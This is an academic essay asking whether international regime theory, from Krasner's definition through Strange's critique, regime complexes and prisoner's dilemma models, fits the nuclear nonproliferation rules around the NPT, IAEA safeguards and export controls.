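# Whether International Regime Theory Applies to the Rules Governing Nuclear Weapons and Other Dangerous Technologies

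## What a regime is, and which nuclear rules are in question

International regime theory, a branch of international relations, studies why states keep to shared rules for decades in many areas even though they have no government above them. Political scientists, most of them in the United States, developed the theory in the 1970s and early 1980s, largely from the study of trade and money. Scholars have since applied it to human rights, the environment and arms. They have disagreed from the start about how well it suits military matters, where misplaced trust can lead to a state's destruction.

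Diplomats who deal with nuclear weapons use the word "regime" freely. In May 2026, a four-week review conference of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the 1968 agreement against the spread of these weapons, became the third in a row to end with no agreed text. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called this "disastrous for this regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The UN Secretary-General's spokesman described the treaty as the cornerstone of the "global nuclear disarmament and non-proliferation regime" in *Secretary-General Disappointed at Lack of Consensus at Nuclear Non-proliferation Conference*. Neither speaker was taking a position in political science, where the word has a technical meaning. The scholars who settled that meaning mostly had subjects other than nuclear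 weapons in mind.

Haggard and Simmons (1987), in *Theories of International Regimes*, explain that interest in regimes grew because the advanced industrial states were cooperating far more than one would expect if world politics were simply a contest in which one side's gain is another's loss. The best-known collection on regimes is a spring 1982 special issue of the journal *International Organization*. Three of its four case studies are about economics, covering the postwar economic order, trade, and the financing of payments deficits, and only one, by the political scientist Robert Jervis, is about security. Hynek (2017), in *Regime Theory as IR Theory*, still found that most theories of regimes came from political economy and earth science, and listed the work from security studies as exceptions.

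### Krasner's definition

Stephen Krasner, who edited the 1982 collection, wrote the definition from which most later authors start. *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner 1982) defines a regime as the "principles, norms, rules, and decision-making procedures around which actor expectations converge" in one area of international relations. States may write these down or leave them unspoken. Road traffic, which Krasner uses as an example in a couple of places, can also help distinguish the four parts.

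| Part | Meaning | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Beliefs about facts, about causes, and about right and wrong | Drivers who cannot predict one another collide, and nobody's hurry is worth a life |
| Norms | Standards of behaviour, put as rights and obligations | Drivers owe one another care and may expect it in return |
| Rules | Specific instructions to do something or refrain from it | Stop at a red light |
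| Decision-making procedures | The usual ways of making and carrying out collective choices | A legislature sets the speed limits, and police and courts apply them |

Converging expectations hold the parts of a regime together. For example, a driver crosses on green at full speed because she expects the cross traffic to stop, and the drivers on the other road know she expects it.

Krasner added that conduct under a regime must involve some sense of general obligation beyond short-term interest, a condition that matters a good deal for nuclear weapons. He suggested that most American drivers would feel some discomfort at running a red light at an empty crossing, even though they would lose nothing by it. A convention about which side to drive on, with no principle or norm behind it, might not count as a regime. In the Korean War and other limited wars, each side left certain enemy sanctuaries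 unbombed. Krasner, following Jervis, denies that this restraint was a regime, because it rested on short-term calculations and changed when power and interests changed. States that accept reciprocity, by contrast, give something up now because they expect others to do the same later, even if nobody has specifically promised to.

A regime is also more than a single agreement. Governments often strike one-off bargains, and a regime is the standing framework that makes such bargains easier to reach. Haggard and Simmons cite the 1978 Bonn summit, where the leading industrial states adopted a package of measures together, as an example of cooperation without a regime.

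Regimes also differ from organisations. Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger (1996) point out in *Interests, Power, Knowledge* that an organisation can act, but a regime cannot, because it is a set of principles, norms, rules and procedures. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, hires inspectors and sends them to reactors, whereas the nonproliferation regime has no staff. Many regimes have an organisation attached, and an organisation such as the United Nations may work in many areas.

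Haggard and Simmons complain that in Krasner's definition principles shade into norms, and norms are hard to tell from rules. They place his definition between a looser one, which treats any regular pattern of behaviour as evidence of a regime and so makes regimes very easy to find, and a stricter one, which counts only explicit agreements among several states. The stricter definition makes regimes easy to identify but leaves out unwritten understandings. Robert Keohane, another founder of the field, later moved towards it and reduced Krasner's four parts to explicit rules that governments have agreed on. Hasenclever and colleagues see the practical appeal of this, since nobody then has to argue over whether an instruction is a norm or a rule. But they also point out that without the distinction, one can no longer say whether a regime has been adjusted or replaced.

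### How regimes change and weaken

In Krasner's view, principles and norms are the defining features of a regime, and many different sets of rules and procedures can serve them. When states alter only the rules or procedures, the change is within the regime. During the 1970s, for example, private banks began to provide much more of the lending to countries with payments deficits. The rules of deficit financing changed, but not the underlying norm that access to such money should be controlled and should depend on the borrower's behaviour.

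When states abandon a regime's principles or norms, either a new regime replaces it or the area is left without one. Krasner's example is the shift in economic thinking from before the Second World War to after it. The older liberal order favoured widening the scope of the market. Under the postwar order, governments were expected to protect their societies from the disruption that markets cause, and Krasner counts this as a different regime.

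A regime weakens when its parts become less coherent or when practice increasingly departs from them, even if nothing replaces it. This differs from a direct challenge to the regime, as the rules protecting diplomats show. Governments weaken those protections when they send spies abroad under diplomatic cover and bug one another's embassies, but their secrecy is a sign that they are not challenging the norm directly. Krasner saw the seizure of American diplomats in Iran as a challenge to the regime's basic principles because the Iranian government approved of the groups that did it. The same reasoning distinguishes a state that builds a secret bomb programme and denies it from one that openly rejects any duty to abstain from nuclear weapons.

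Such judgements are hard to make from behaviour alone, as a dispute over trade shows. In the 1970s, industrial countries began to give poorer countries special treatment, despite the norm that all members of the trading system should receive the same terms. The industrial countries described this as a temporary exception, while speakers for the Third World described it as the beginning of a fairer order founded on redistribution. Both sides were looking at the same rules but disagreed about whether the regime had changed. Krasner took the special treatment as a sign that the liberal regime had weakened.

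### Regimes between causes and conduct

Krasner calls regimes "intervening variables" in his subtitle. In his model, basic causes, above all power and interest, lead states to set up a regime, which then affects what states do and how things turn out.

Theorists disagree about which causes matter most. Those who stress power include supporters of hegemonic stability theory, who hold that one dominant state creates and maintains regimes, which weaken as its dominance does. Those who stress interest often follow Keohane's functional theory, in which self-interested states keep regimes because they supply information and make agreements easier to reach. A third school stresses knowledge. In an example Krasner cites, governments set quarantine rules mainly for political reasons until scientists found the microbe that causes cholera and learned that mosquitoes carry yellow fever, which gave states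 a shared scientific basis for common rules. Krasner treats knowledge, along with custom, as a supplement to power and interest, whereas later writers in the knowledge school give it a larger role.

The regime, the middle link of the chain, may have no effect of its own. If states change their conduct as soon as power or interests shift, the regime was only a label for an arrangement that other forces sustained. If their conduct stays steady for years after such a shift, it is more likely that the rules have some influence. Hasenclever and colleagues distinguish two things a researcher could measure: effectiveness, meaning that members obey the rules and the regime achieves its purpose, and resilience, meaning that the regime survives outside shocks.

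The 1982 volume contains three views of whether regimes matter. Susan Strange thought regimes an illusion that hides the power and interests at work. Keohane, Jervis, Arthur Stein and most of the other contributors thought regimes matter under restricted conditions, chiefly where states deciding separately would all end up worse off than necessary. Oran Young, and Raymond Hopkins with Donald Puchala, thought regimes are everywhere, in any lasting pattern of conduct.

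A reader who takes the last view can easily find a nuclear regime, since Hopkins and Puchala expect one even between rival major powers. For the middle group, whether a nuclear regime exists is an open question. Krasner wrote that regimes are irrelevant where each state wants only to widen the gap between its own gains and its rival's, and that security comes closer to this condition than most economic issues do.

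### The nuclear rules

"Nuclear rules" covers several quite different arrangements. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Eleventh Review Conference of the Parties*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres described a "web of instruments" against the use, spread and testing of nuclear weapons, with the NPT as its bedrock.

The NPT rests on what Gaillot (2026), in *Is the NPT too big to fail?*, calls a "grand bargain". States without nuclear weapons agree not to get them, states that have them commit to eventual disarmament, and all members keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). The five states that qualify are the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain,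 France and China.

The two groups took on unequal duties. Under Article I, the five may not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help a state without such weapons to make them. Under Article II, all other members promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire them. Article VI obliges every member to negotiate "in good faith" towards an end to the arms race and towards disarmament, but it sets no deadline or target. A member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk, and it must name those events in its notice. The treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and in May 1995 the members extended it indefinitely. They normally meet every five years to review how it is working.

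According to Wilfred Wan's *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference* (2026), the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has 190 member states. India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003, all have nuclear weapons. These four and the five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises together held 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to figures from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI reported in The Jakarta Post's *'Looming' risk of nuclear arms race, UN proliferation meeting hears* (2026).

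The IAEA uses safeguards to check whether states keep the promise in Article II. Each treaty member without nuclear weapons must conclude an agreement with the IAEA that covers all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, from natural uranium to plutonium. The state keeps and reports accounts of this material, and inspectors compare them with what they find on site to detect any diversion to weapons. Article III does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to conclude such agreements.

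The practice is older than the NPT. According to the Arms Control Association, the IAEA dates from 1957 and concluded its first safeguards agreement, with Canada, in 1959. The practice has also grown since. A timeline from the US Department of Energy (2021) records that the agency uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq in 1991, and that in 1995 its board reaffirmed that inspectors should verify that a state's declarations are complete as well as correct, which means looking for what a government has left out. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field checks across 191 states, verified more than 24,000 seals and kept nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras running. This work depends on access. CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its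 report says* (2026) reports that, as of November 2026, Iran had not let inspectors enter the plant or shown them its design plans.

Under Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, every member, with or without nuclear weapons, promises to export nuclear material and specialised equipment to states without nuclear weapons only if safeguards apply to the material involved. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on common guidelines for such exports. The group has no treaty of its own, so its members' commitment to the guidelines is political rather than legal.

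The United States and the Soviet Union also limited their own arsenals, mostly through bilateral treaties. In 1972 they restricted defences against ballistic missiles and froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. In 1987 they agreed to eliminate a whole class of ground-launched missiles. These agreements governed the rivalry between two nuclear-armed states, whereas the NPT deals mainly with states without nuclear weapons.

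Finally, the non-use of nuclear weapons is a record of conduct with very little law behind it. No state has used one in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, but the nuclear-armed states have never accepted a general ban on use. Scholars disagree about whether this restraint comes from a norm, from fear of retaliation or from a lack of occasions when use would have been advantageous. Krasner's remarks on the Korean War show why the answer affects whether a regime exists.

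### Three questions for the evidence

Whether these rules meet the definition depends largely on what one counts as evidence of a regime. According to Hasenclever and colleagues, some scholars identify a regime by its written rules, others by whether states comply, and others by how governments justify a breach and how their peers respond. The NPT meets the written-rules test much better than non-use does, but non-use has a long record of conduct in its favour. The nuclear rules might therefore amount to one regime, several, or a regime in some parts and mere prudence in others.

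To explain the nuclear rules, regime theory would have to account for why so many states gave up the most powerful weapon available, and why they made that promise permanent in 1995. The rival causes also lead to different predictions. If the rules depend on a dominant state, they should decay as its power declines. On Stein's argument from interest, the regime may instead grow stronger, because smaller states may begin to contribute their share once they see that the leader will no longer do it for them.

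To show that nuclear rules change what states do, one needs cases in which a state had the motive and means to break them but held back. Many who work on arms control are sure that the rules do change behaviour. *Risky Business*, a paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a research and advocacy group in Washington, credits the NPT and the arrangements around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. But states choose whether to join a treaty, and those that never wanted the bomb had the least reason to stay out. Crediting the treaty with all of its members' restraint therefore risks a selection effect, counting restraint that would have occurred without it. Keohane similarly warned that a scholar who infers a regime from states' behaviour cannot then use that regime to explain the same behaviour.

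## Conceptual analysis: do the nuclear rules meet the definition?

Before 1987, scholars who wrote about the nonproliferation regime mostly assumed that it existed. Smith (1987), in *Explaining the non-proliferation regime*, listed several recent books and articles that did so, and pointed out that nobody had systematically checked the claim against the academic definition. The simplest way to check it is to look for a text or practice that fits each of the four parts of Krasner's definition.

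### Krasner's four parts

The main principle behind the nuclear rules is the belief that a world with more nuclear-armed states is more dangerous. NPT members declare in the treaty's preamble that the spread of nuclear weapons "would seriously enhance the danger of nuclear war". The treaty also depends on the belief that states can share reactors and fuel without spreading nuclear weapons, as long as inspectors keep track of the material.

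Some scholars reject the main belief. Smith acknowledges that the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that more nuclear-armed states might be better, and that Shai Feldman wanted to manage the spread of the weapons, especially in the Middle East, instead of preventing it. This does limited damage to the case for a regime, because Krasner's definition concerns the expectations of the actors, here mainly governments. Few governments have publicly defended Waltz's position, and they agree much more about the danger than about the fairness of the arrangement. India, a persistent critic of the treaty, has objected chiefly to its division of the world into states that may have nuclear weapons and states that may not.

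The norms are the treaty's duties not to spread nuclear weapons, not to acquire them and to negotiate towards disarmament (Articles I, II and VI). Article II illustrates Haggard and Simmons's complaint that norms are hard to tell from rules, since a promise not to make nuclear weapons is both a general duty and a specific prohibition. This overlap doesn't affect whether the nuclear rules meet the definition. Members also disagree about how the duties relate, which is a harder problem. Many states without nuclear weapons see Articles II and VI as two halves of a bargain, while the five nuclear-weapon states have tended to treat the duty not to acquire the weapons as independent of Article VI.

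The rules on nuclear material are detailed. For example, the IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material with which someone might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, it is the amount that contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The main exporting countries keep "trigger lists" of items, such as reactor vessels and parts for enrichment plants, that they will sell only if the buyer accepts safeguards. Article VI, which covers disarmament, has no comparable rules, and states have not agreed who would check that the five nuclear-weapon states were disarming.

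The nuclear rules also include decision-making procedures, although the treaty's members borrowed most of them from other institutions. The NPT has no secretariat or court. Its review conferences work by consensus, and amending the text requires the votes of a majority of all members, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member that sits on the IAEA's Board of Governors. Inspectors report breaches of safeguards to the agency's director general, who passes the reports to the 35-state Board. The Board can then refer the case to the UN Security Council, as it did with North Korea in 1993 and Iran in 2006. The five nuclear-weapon states are also the Council's permanent members, and each has a veto.

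The ban on spreading nuclear weapons therefore has all four parts. The duty to disarm has a principle and a norm, but hardly any rules and no procedure for judging whether a state has met it. Non-use has at most an unwritten norm.

Smith similarly started from Krasner's definition and compared it with the treaty and the practices around it. He then applied a list of conditions drawn mostly from Jervis's work on security regimes, and considered Strange's objections. He concluded that the system of cooperation on nonproliferation is a regime, but that the leading theories could not explain its origins. This classification doesn't establish that the regime affects what states do, since a set of rules can have all four parts of Krasner's definition and still have little effect.

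### Who is inside the regime?

Three years later, Tate (1990), in *Regime-Building in the Non-Proliferation System*, also treated the main nonproliferation institutions, agreements and understandings as a single regime. He argued that self-interest and learning best explain why it persists. In his view, states turn to nuclear weapons more for political reasons than because the technology has become available, so efforts to strengthen the regime should begin with politics. He expected new challenges but thought a collapse unlikely.

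Brzoska (1992) replied to Tate in the same journal with *Is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation System a Regime?* He objected that people who use the regime approach are often unclear about who belongs to a regime, and that this is especially hard to settle for nonproliferation, with its many treaties, arrangements and national policies. He thought it made more sense to speak of several nonproliferation regimes.

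France illustrates this difficulty. It stayed out of the NPT until 1992, but in 1968 it announced that it would behave exactly like a state that had joined. In 1975 it met with the other main exporters to work out the suppliers' guidelines. A scholar who judges membership by signatures would have put France outside the regime for more than two decades, while one who judges by conduct or expectations would have put it mostly inside. North Korea poses the reverse problem. At the 2005 review conference, two years after North Korea announced its withdrawal, the conference president took the country's nameplate off display but kept it in the room to avoid prejudging whether North Korea was still a member.

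Brzoska's second objection is that national decisions also respond to norms outside any regime between states. Japan's prime minister declared in 1967 that the country would not possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them onto its territory. The NPT, which opened for signature the following year, does not ban members from allowing nuclear weapons onto their territory, and several have hosted American ones. If a domestic norm restrained Japanese leaders, a scholar who looks only at interstate rules will overstate the treaty's effect. Brzoska attributes the neglect of such norms to regime analysis's focus on states, and warns that policy advice based on this analysis alone is misleading.

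These objections count more against one way of using the concept than against the existence of a regime. Brzoska himself grants that the regimes, in the plural, have an important place in nonproliferation. Unclear membership is also less serious when the outsiders are few and known. But his point about domestic norms still holds, because meeting Krasner's definition does not show that the regime is the main source of restraint.

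### Jervis's test

Krasner took his condition about short-term interest from Jervis, whom he quotes as saying that a regime must involve "more than the following of short-run self-interest". The restraints in the Korean War fail this test. American commanders generally left airfields in China alone, and the communist side did not bomb American bases in Japan. Each side could see that attacking the other's sanctuary would invite an attack on its own, so neither needed to feel any obligation, or to expect a later reward, to hold back.

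Outward behaviour alone cannot show whether a regime exists, as Krasner's comparison of two theories of the balance of power illustrates. In Waltz's theory, states check one another's power because the international system pushes them to, whatever they intend. In Morton Kaplan's, the balance lasts only if states commit themselves to rules that limit their immediate pursuit of power, above all a rule against destroying any essential member of the system. An observer might see the same alliances and moderate peace settlements in both cases. Only Kaplan's version is a regime, because it requires states to accept limits on themselves.

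Deterrence between nuclear-armed rivals looks much more like Waltz's version. A government that refrains from launching because it expects retaliation is following its short-run interest and needs no shared norm. Jervis judged that US-Soviet relations in the early 1980s were not a regime, since their rules reflected the two states' power and interests fairly directly. Non-use against countries that have no nuclear weapons is a better candidate for a regime. The United States fought in Vietnam for years without using nuclear weapons, although North Vietnam had none to retaliate with. Some scholars attribute such restraint to a nuclear taboo, a norm that using these weapons is wrong in itself. However, American leaders may also have feared the reaction of North Vietnam's nuclear-armed allies, or seen few useful targets.

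The ban on acquiring nuclear weapons does better on this test, at least for some states. Krasner borrows a comparison with friendship from the economist Fred Hirsch, in which both friends gain over the years but the exchange is very unlikely to balance at any given moment. The NPT is similarly uneven. A state that joins without nuclear weapons immediately gives up the option of acquiring them, whereas its neighbours' restraint and disarmament by the five nuclear-weapon states come later, if at all. In 1995 the non-nuclear states also agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely, so they could no longer bargain by threatening to let it lapse.

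The test is hard to apply to other members. Haggard and Simmons measure a regime's strength by how far states comply when their short-term interests conflict with its rules. New Zealand has never tried to build a bomb and faces no such conflict, so its compliance is almost no evidence of the regime's strength.

Export controls involve a more visible sacrifice. A government that refuses to let a company sell a plant for extracting plutonium loses the contract at once, but gains security only if rival exporters also refuse. This is close to what Krasner means by reciprocity. In 1978 France backed out of a contract to supply such a plant to Pakistan, but it did so under American pressure, and a supplier that gives way to a powerful ally may also be following its short-run interest. Safeguards require a similar exchange, in which a state opens its sites to inspectors and in return learns something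 about its neighbours' programmes.

The test has a weakness because Jervis does not say when the short run ends. States can pass without being altruistic, for example by keeping a rule because it will benefit them over twenty years. Whether they pass therefore depends on their leaders' reasons and time horizons, which are hard to observe.

### Strange's objections

Jervis excluded arrangements that simply reflect power. Susan Strange thought nearly everything her colleagues called a regime simply reflected power. *Cave! hic dragones* (Strange, 2009), the Spanish edition of her 1982 essay, warns of five "dragons": the study of regimes is a largely American fashion, and the concept is vague, carries hidden values, makes a changing world look static and focuses too narrowly on the state.

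She finds the word "regime" vague because it had very different meanings in the 1982 volume. Some contributors meant arrangements that governments have agreed on and usually run with the help of an organisation. Others used the word so broadly that it could cover almost any fairly stable distribution of the power to influence outcomes. Scholars who use the narrow meaning are asking the old question of whether international institutions can change what states do, while those who use the broad one are returning to equally old questions about power.

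Strange also thought that the word "regime" misleads. In French, a *régime* is either a diet, often one that a doctor prescribes, or a government, often a harsh one. Both involve discipline and somebody in authority, but the international system has no such authority. She held that security since 1945 had rested on a balance of power between the United States and the Soviet Union, each of which kept building weapons and intervened in countries near its borders or within its sphere. She considered attempts to fix parts of this changing relationship in place unconvincing, citing the NPT and the Soviet-American arms talks as examples.

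Her point about values applies fairly strongly to the nuclear rules. According to the English abstract of *Cave! hic dragones*, the concept is "value-biased towards order rather than change or equity". A scholar who asks only whether the nonproliferation regime is stable may never ask who benefits from its stability. The treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons and block any amendment. Describing this as a set of converging expectations leaves out much of what India or Egypt would say about it.

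*Cave 'Cave! Hic dragones'*, a later reply by a scholar who draws on the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, argues that Strange underestimated how original the concept was. It also argues that she exaggerated how far the concept commits anyone to a static, orderly and state-centred picture of the world, so critics of the existing order can use it too. Events have also counted against her judgement of the NPT. According to Krasner, Strange held that such arrangements are easily upset when bargaining power or perceived national interests shift. The Soviet Union's breakup, nine years after her essay appeared, was a very large shift in power, yet within four more years the treaty's members had made it permanent. A follower of Strange could answer that the United States came out of that shift stronger and wanted the treaty to last.

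Her warning is still a useful check on whether the label adds anything. Haggard and Simmons apply a similar check to the postwar "oil regime" that Keohane described. They find that market conditions, national regulation and American power explain what happened, and that talk of shared expectations adds nothing. The concept has more to describe in nuclear exports, which have written guidelines and lists, although American power was important there too.

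### Why behaviour is not enough

Kratochwil and Ruggie (1986), in *International organization*, concede to Strange that the concept of a regime is woolly. They agree that scholars have no settled way to tell where one regime ends and another begins, or how much order an area needs before it has a regime. But they think definitions can improve only up to a point, because "regime", like "power" or "state", is a concept that scholars construct for their purposes, and people will always contest it. Vague boundaries are not enough to disqualify the concept, since most concepts in political science have them too.

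Their own criticism is about method. A regime consists of shared understandings of what conduct is acceptable, yet most researchers study it by watching what states do and inferring the understandings from that. One of their examples is the 1985 NPT review, which the treaty came through successfully even though many of the states that had freely joined were protesting that its terms were unfair. Their continued membership alone does not show whether they accepted the treaty as legitimate despite its faults, had given up hope of anything better, or feared the consequences of leaving.

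Violations are just as ambiguous. Kratochwil and Ruggie point out that drunk driving does not refute the law against it, even if half the population drives drunk. Whether the norm survives depends on how the community judges and responds to violations. A researcher therefore has to study the excuses governments offer and whether other governments accept them. In 1968, after domestic unrest, France restricted imports and asked its trading partners for sympathy and understanding. It got both, although it had no good case under the trade rules.

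The same approach applies to India's nuclear test of 1974. India had not joined the NPT and had no duty under it to explain the test, but it still described the test as a peaceful nuclear explosion. That wording suggests that India's leaders expected others to disapprove of a weapons test. Canada, which had supplied the reactor that made the plutonium, rejected the description and ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporters tightened their rules. These responses indicate a norm that extended beyond the treaty's members.

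Kratochwil and Ruggie argue that researchers should weigh governments' statements as judiciously as any other evidence, even though governments can use the language of rules to disguise their interests. A norm can survive some violations, but they accept that widespread, persistent and unexcused violations are enough on their own to show that it is absent. By that standard, the ban on new nuclear-armed states clearly counts as a norm, since most states keep to it and those suspected of breaking it usually deny doing so or offer a justification.

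Kratochwil and Ruggie also disagree with Krasner's view that growing incoherence among a regime's parts is a sign of weakness. They note that the postwar trade regime combined two conflicting lines of reasoning from the start, one favouring freer trade and the other letting governments protect their own economies, and that governments lived with this quite easily. They add that the United States Constitution is robust without being very coherent. The NPT's aims are also in tension, because its members promise both to spread civilian nuclear technology and to stop some of its uses. On their view, this tension does not disqualify the NPT as a regime. It would matter more whether members still argue from the same shared understandings when the aims conflict.

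### Several regimes instead of one

Brzoska's suggestion that there are several nonproliferation regimes leaves open how they relate to one another. The concept of a regime complex, which comes from a very different field, offers an answer. In *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004), Raustiala and Victor studied the rules on who owns seeds and plant genes. They found five separate international institutions, including a convention on plant breeders' rights, a trade agreement on patents and the UN's biodiversity convention. They called these a regime complex, meaning a set of partly overlapping institutions that govern one issue with no agreed ranking. States had created the agreements in different forums with different participants, so a decision in one did not automatically bind the others.

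The nuclear rules have much the same structure, as the table shows.

| Arrangement | Participants | Main demand | Deciding body |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | 190 states | No new nuclear-armed states; negotiation towards disarmament | Review conferences |
| IAEA safeguards | Nearly all NPT members without nuclear weapons, and some sites elsewhere | Accounts and inspection of nuclear material | IAEA Board of Governors |
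| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 48 exporting countries | Conditions on nuclear sales | The group itself, by consensus |
| Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) | All UN members | Laws to keep weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups | Security Council |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | More than 70 states, none with nuclear weapons | A complete ban, including on possession | Meetings of its members |

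This view removes the need to decide whether France was "in the regime" before 1992, when it took part in the supplier arrangement but not in the NPT.

The nuclear rules also developed in several of the ways Raustiala and Victor expected of regime complexes. They predicted that governments would look for the forum that suits them best. States frustrated with the slow pace of disarmament in the NPT reviews took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, and negotiated the 2017 prohibition treaty under its authority. Raustiala and Victor also predicted that negotiators would adopt broad rules and settle the details in practice. Article III of the NPT does not list the equipment whose export it restricts, and the exporting countries drew up their trigger lists afterwards.

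Inconsistencies between agreements are another expected feature. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its requirement that buyers place all their nuclear activities under safeguards. NPT members without nuclear weapons must accept such safeguards, so India received civilian nuclear trade on easier terms than states that had renounced nuclear weapons. The prohibition treaty includes a clause meant to limit such conflicts, of the kind Raustiala and Victor call a savings clause. It preserves members' duties under earlier agreements if these are consistent with the new treaty, though governments can still disagree about which duties are consistent.

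The concept of a regime complex loses some precision. One can ask whether a single regime is growing stronger or weaker, but a complex may do both at once, for instance if inspections improve while disarmament stalls. The outer boundary is also no clearer, since someone still has to decide whether a missile export agreement or a treaty on nuclear terrorism belongs to the complex. Kratochwil and Ruggie already objected in 1986 that placing regimes inside larger "meta-regimes" is a typical example of the boundary problem and does not resolve it.

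The nuclear case also fits the definition imperfectly because its parts are somewhat ranked. Most governments treat the NPT as the foundation for the rest, and under the UN Charter, members' obligations to carry out Security Council decisions prevail over their other treaty duties. Raustiala and Victor require each component to rest on an explicit agreement, so the practice of not using nuclear weapons does not belong in a nuclear regime complex unless one loosens their definition.

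### A loose verdict and a strict one

The loose definition accepts any lasting pattern of conduct as evidence of shared norms. By that definition, the nuclear rules are a regime, and so are non-use and the arms limits between Washington and Moscow. But meeting this definition means little, because the restraints of the Korean War would meet it too.

A strict definition would require explicit agreement among several states and, following Jervis, cooperation that goes beyond short-run self-interest. The ban on acquiring nuclear weapons, together with safeguards and export controls, probably meets it. The rules are written and detailed, and some states have made real sacrifices to keep them, although many others have sacrificed little and American pressure makes some cases harder to judge. Article VI is part of the same treaty, but it has no rules or procedure of its own and so would not qualify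 as a separate disarmament regime. The Soviet-American treaties were explicit but had only two parties, and non-use rests on no general agreement. A strict definition therefore supports the phrase "nonproliferation regime", but not the idea of one regime that covers everything states do with nuclear weapons.

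## Formal models: why security regimes were expected to be rare

Jervis's test requires states to look beyond their short-run interests. Scholars use formal models to work out when self-interested states would do so. The modeller gives each state a few choices and fixed preferences, then calculates what it would choose. Early work on regimes relied heavily on one such model, the prisoner's dilemma.

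### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two rival states have agreed to stop building missiles, and each can either keep the agreement or secretly break it. The table gives illustrative payoffs for one round, with the first state's payoff listed first.

| | Rival complies | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **First state complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First state cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If its rival complies, the first state gets 5 by cheating and 3 by complying. If its rival cheats, the first state gets 1 by cheating and 0 by complying. Each state does better by cheating in both cases, so both cheat and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had complied. Game theorists label the four payoffs T (5, for cheating a state that complies), R (3, when both comply), P (1, when both cheat) and S (0, for complying when the other cheats).

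In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) compared the prisoner's dilemma with a milder problem, Rousseau's stag hunt. The hunters can trap a stag if everyone stays at his post, but they lose it if one of them runs after a rabbit. Every hunter prefers the stag, so he will leave his post only if he doubts the others. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a state does better by cheating even if it trusts its rival completely.

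Repetition changes the calculation. Let d be the weight that a state puts on the next round, where the present round counts as 1. It is lower when a government is impatient or doubts that the relationship will last. Suppose each state complies until the other cheats, and then cheats for good. A state that always complies gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − d) in total. A state that cheats gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + d/(1 − d). Complying is at least as good when

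d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

This assumes that each side detects cheating immediately. If cheating goes undetected for three rounds, the cheater collects 5 three times before its payoff falls to 1. The condition then becomes d³ ≥ 0.5, so d must be at least 0.79. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, therefore considered whether states can tell cooperation from defection, as well as how much they care about the future.

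Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each state expects the other to cheat in every round, cheating is still its best choice, however patient it is. Expectations therefore matter a good deal even in a model where every state is self-interested, and Krasner defines regimes in terms of converging expectations.

### Why self-interested states would want a regime

Keohane's functional theory starts from the same kind of reasoning. *The Demand for International Regimes* (Keohane 1982) argued that hegemonic stability theory explains when a dominant state will supply regimes but not why other states want them. That theory also doesn't explain why regimes often change later than the distribution of power does, or why there were many more of them in the late twentieth century than in the nineteenth, when Britain was supposedly dominant.

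He answers that regimes resemble contracts more than governments. States that negotiate every problem separately have to find out what the others are doing, bargain from scratch each time, and manage without a court. A regime gives them regular meetings, agreed standards and information about one another's conduct, which make further agreements easier to reach. In the example above, inspections would help by exposing cheating sooner. Keohane later argued in *After Hegemony* that states can cooperate without a dominant power, and that regimes can help them do so.

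Keohane assumed that states generally respond rationally to incentives. He treated joining a regime as voluntary, but only within limits that powerful states help to set, so a weak state may "choose" an unequal agreement because its alternatives are worse. He tried to explain how regimes typically grow and decay, and did not claim to predict a particular government's decisions. Most of his evidence came from trade and money, and his theory fits the origins of the nuclear rules less well.

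Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, divided the problems that regimes solve into two types. In a collaboration problem, such as the prisoner's dilemma, each state is tempted to break an agreement that would benefit them all, so states need ways to detect cheating and secure compliance. In a coordination problem, states mainly want to avoid a particular bad outcome. For example, two countries that broadcast on the same radio frequency jam each other. They may disagree over who should have which frequency, but once they settle this, the agreement is self-enforcing because a state that departs from it immediately hurts itself.

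A ban on acquiring nuclear weapons is mostly a collaboration problem between rivals, each of which might gain by arming secretly. A nuclear crisis is closer to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Stein thought states could solve this game either by settling who gives way or by collaborating on a compromise. Jervis argued in his 1982 article that the superpowers' shared wish to avoid all-out war was not enough for a regime, because either side could prevent the war alone by backing down, and the other could exploit this.

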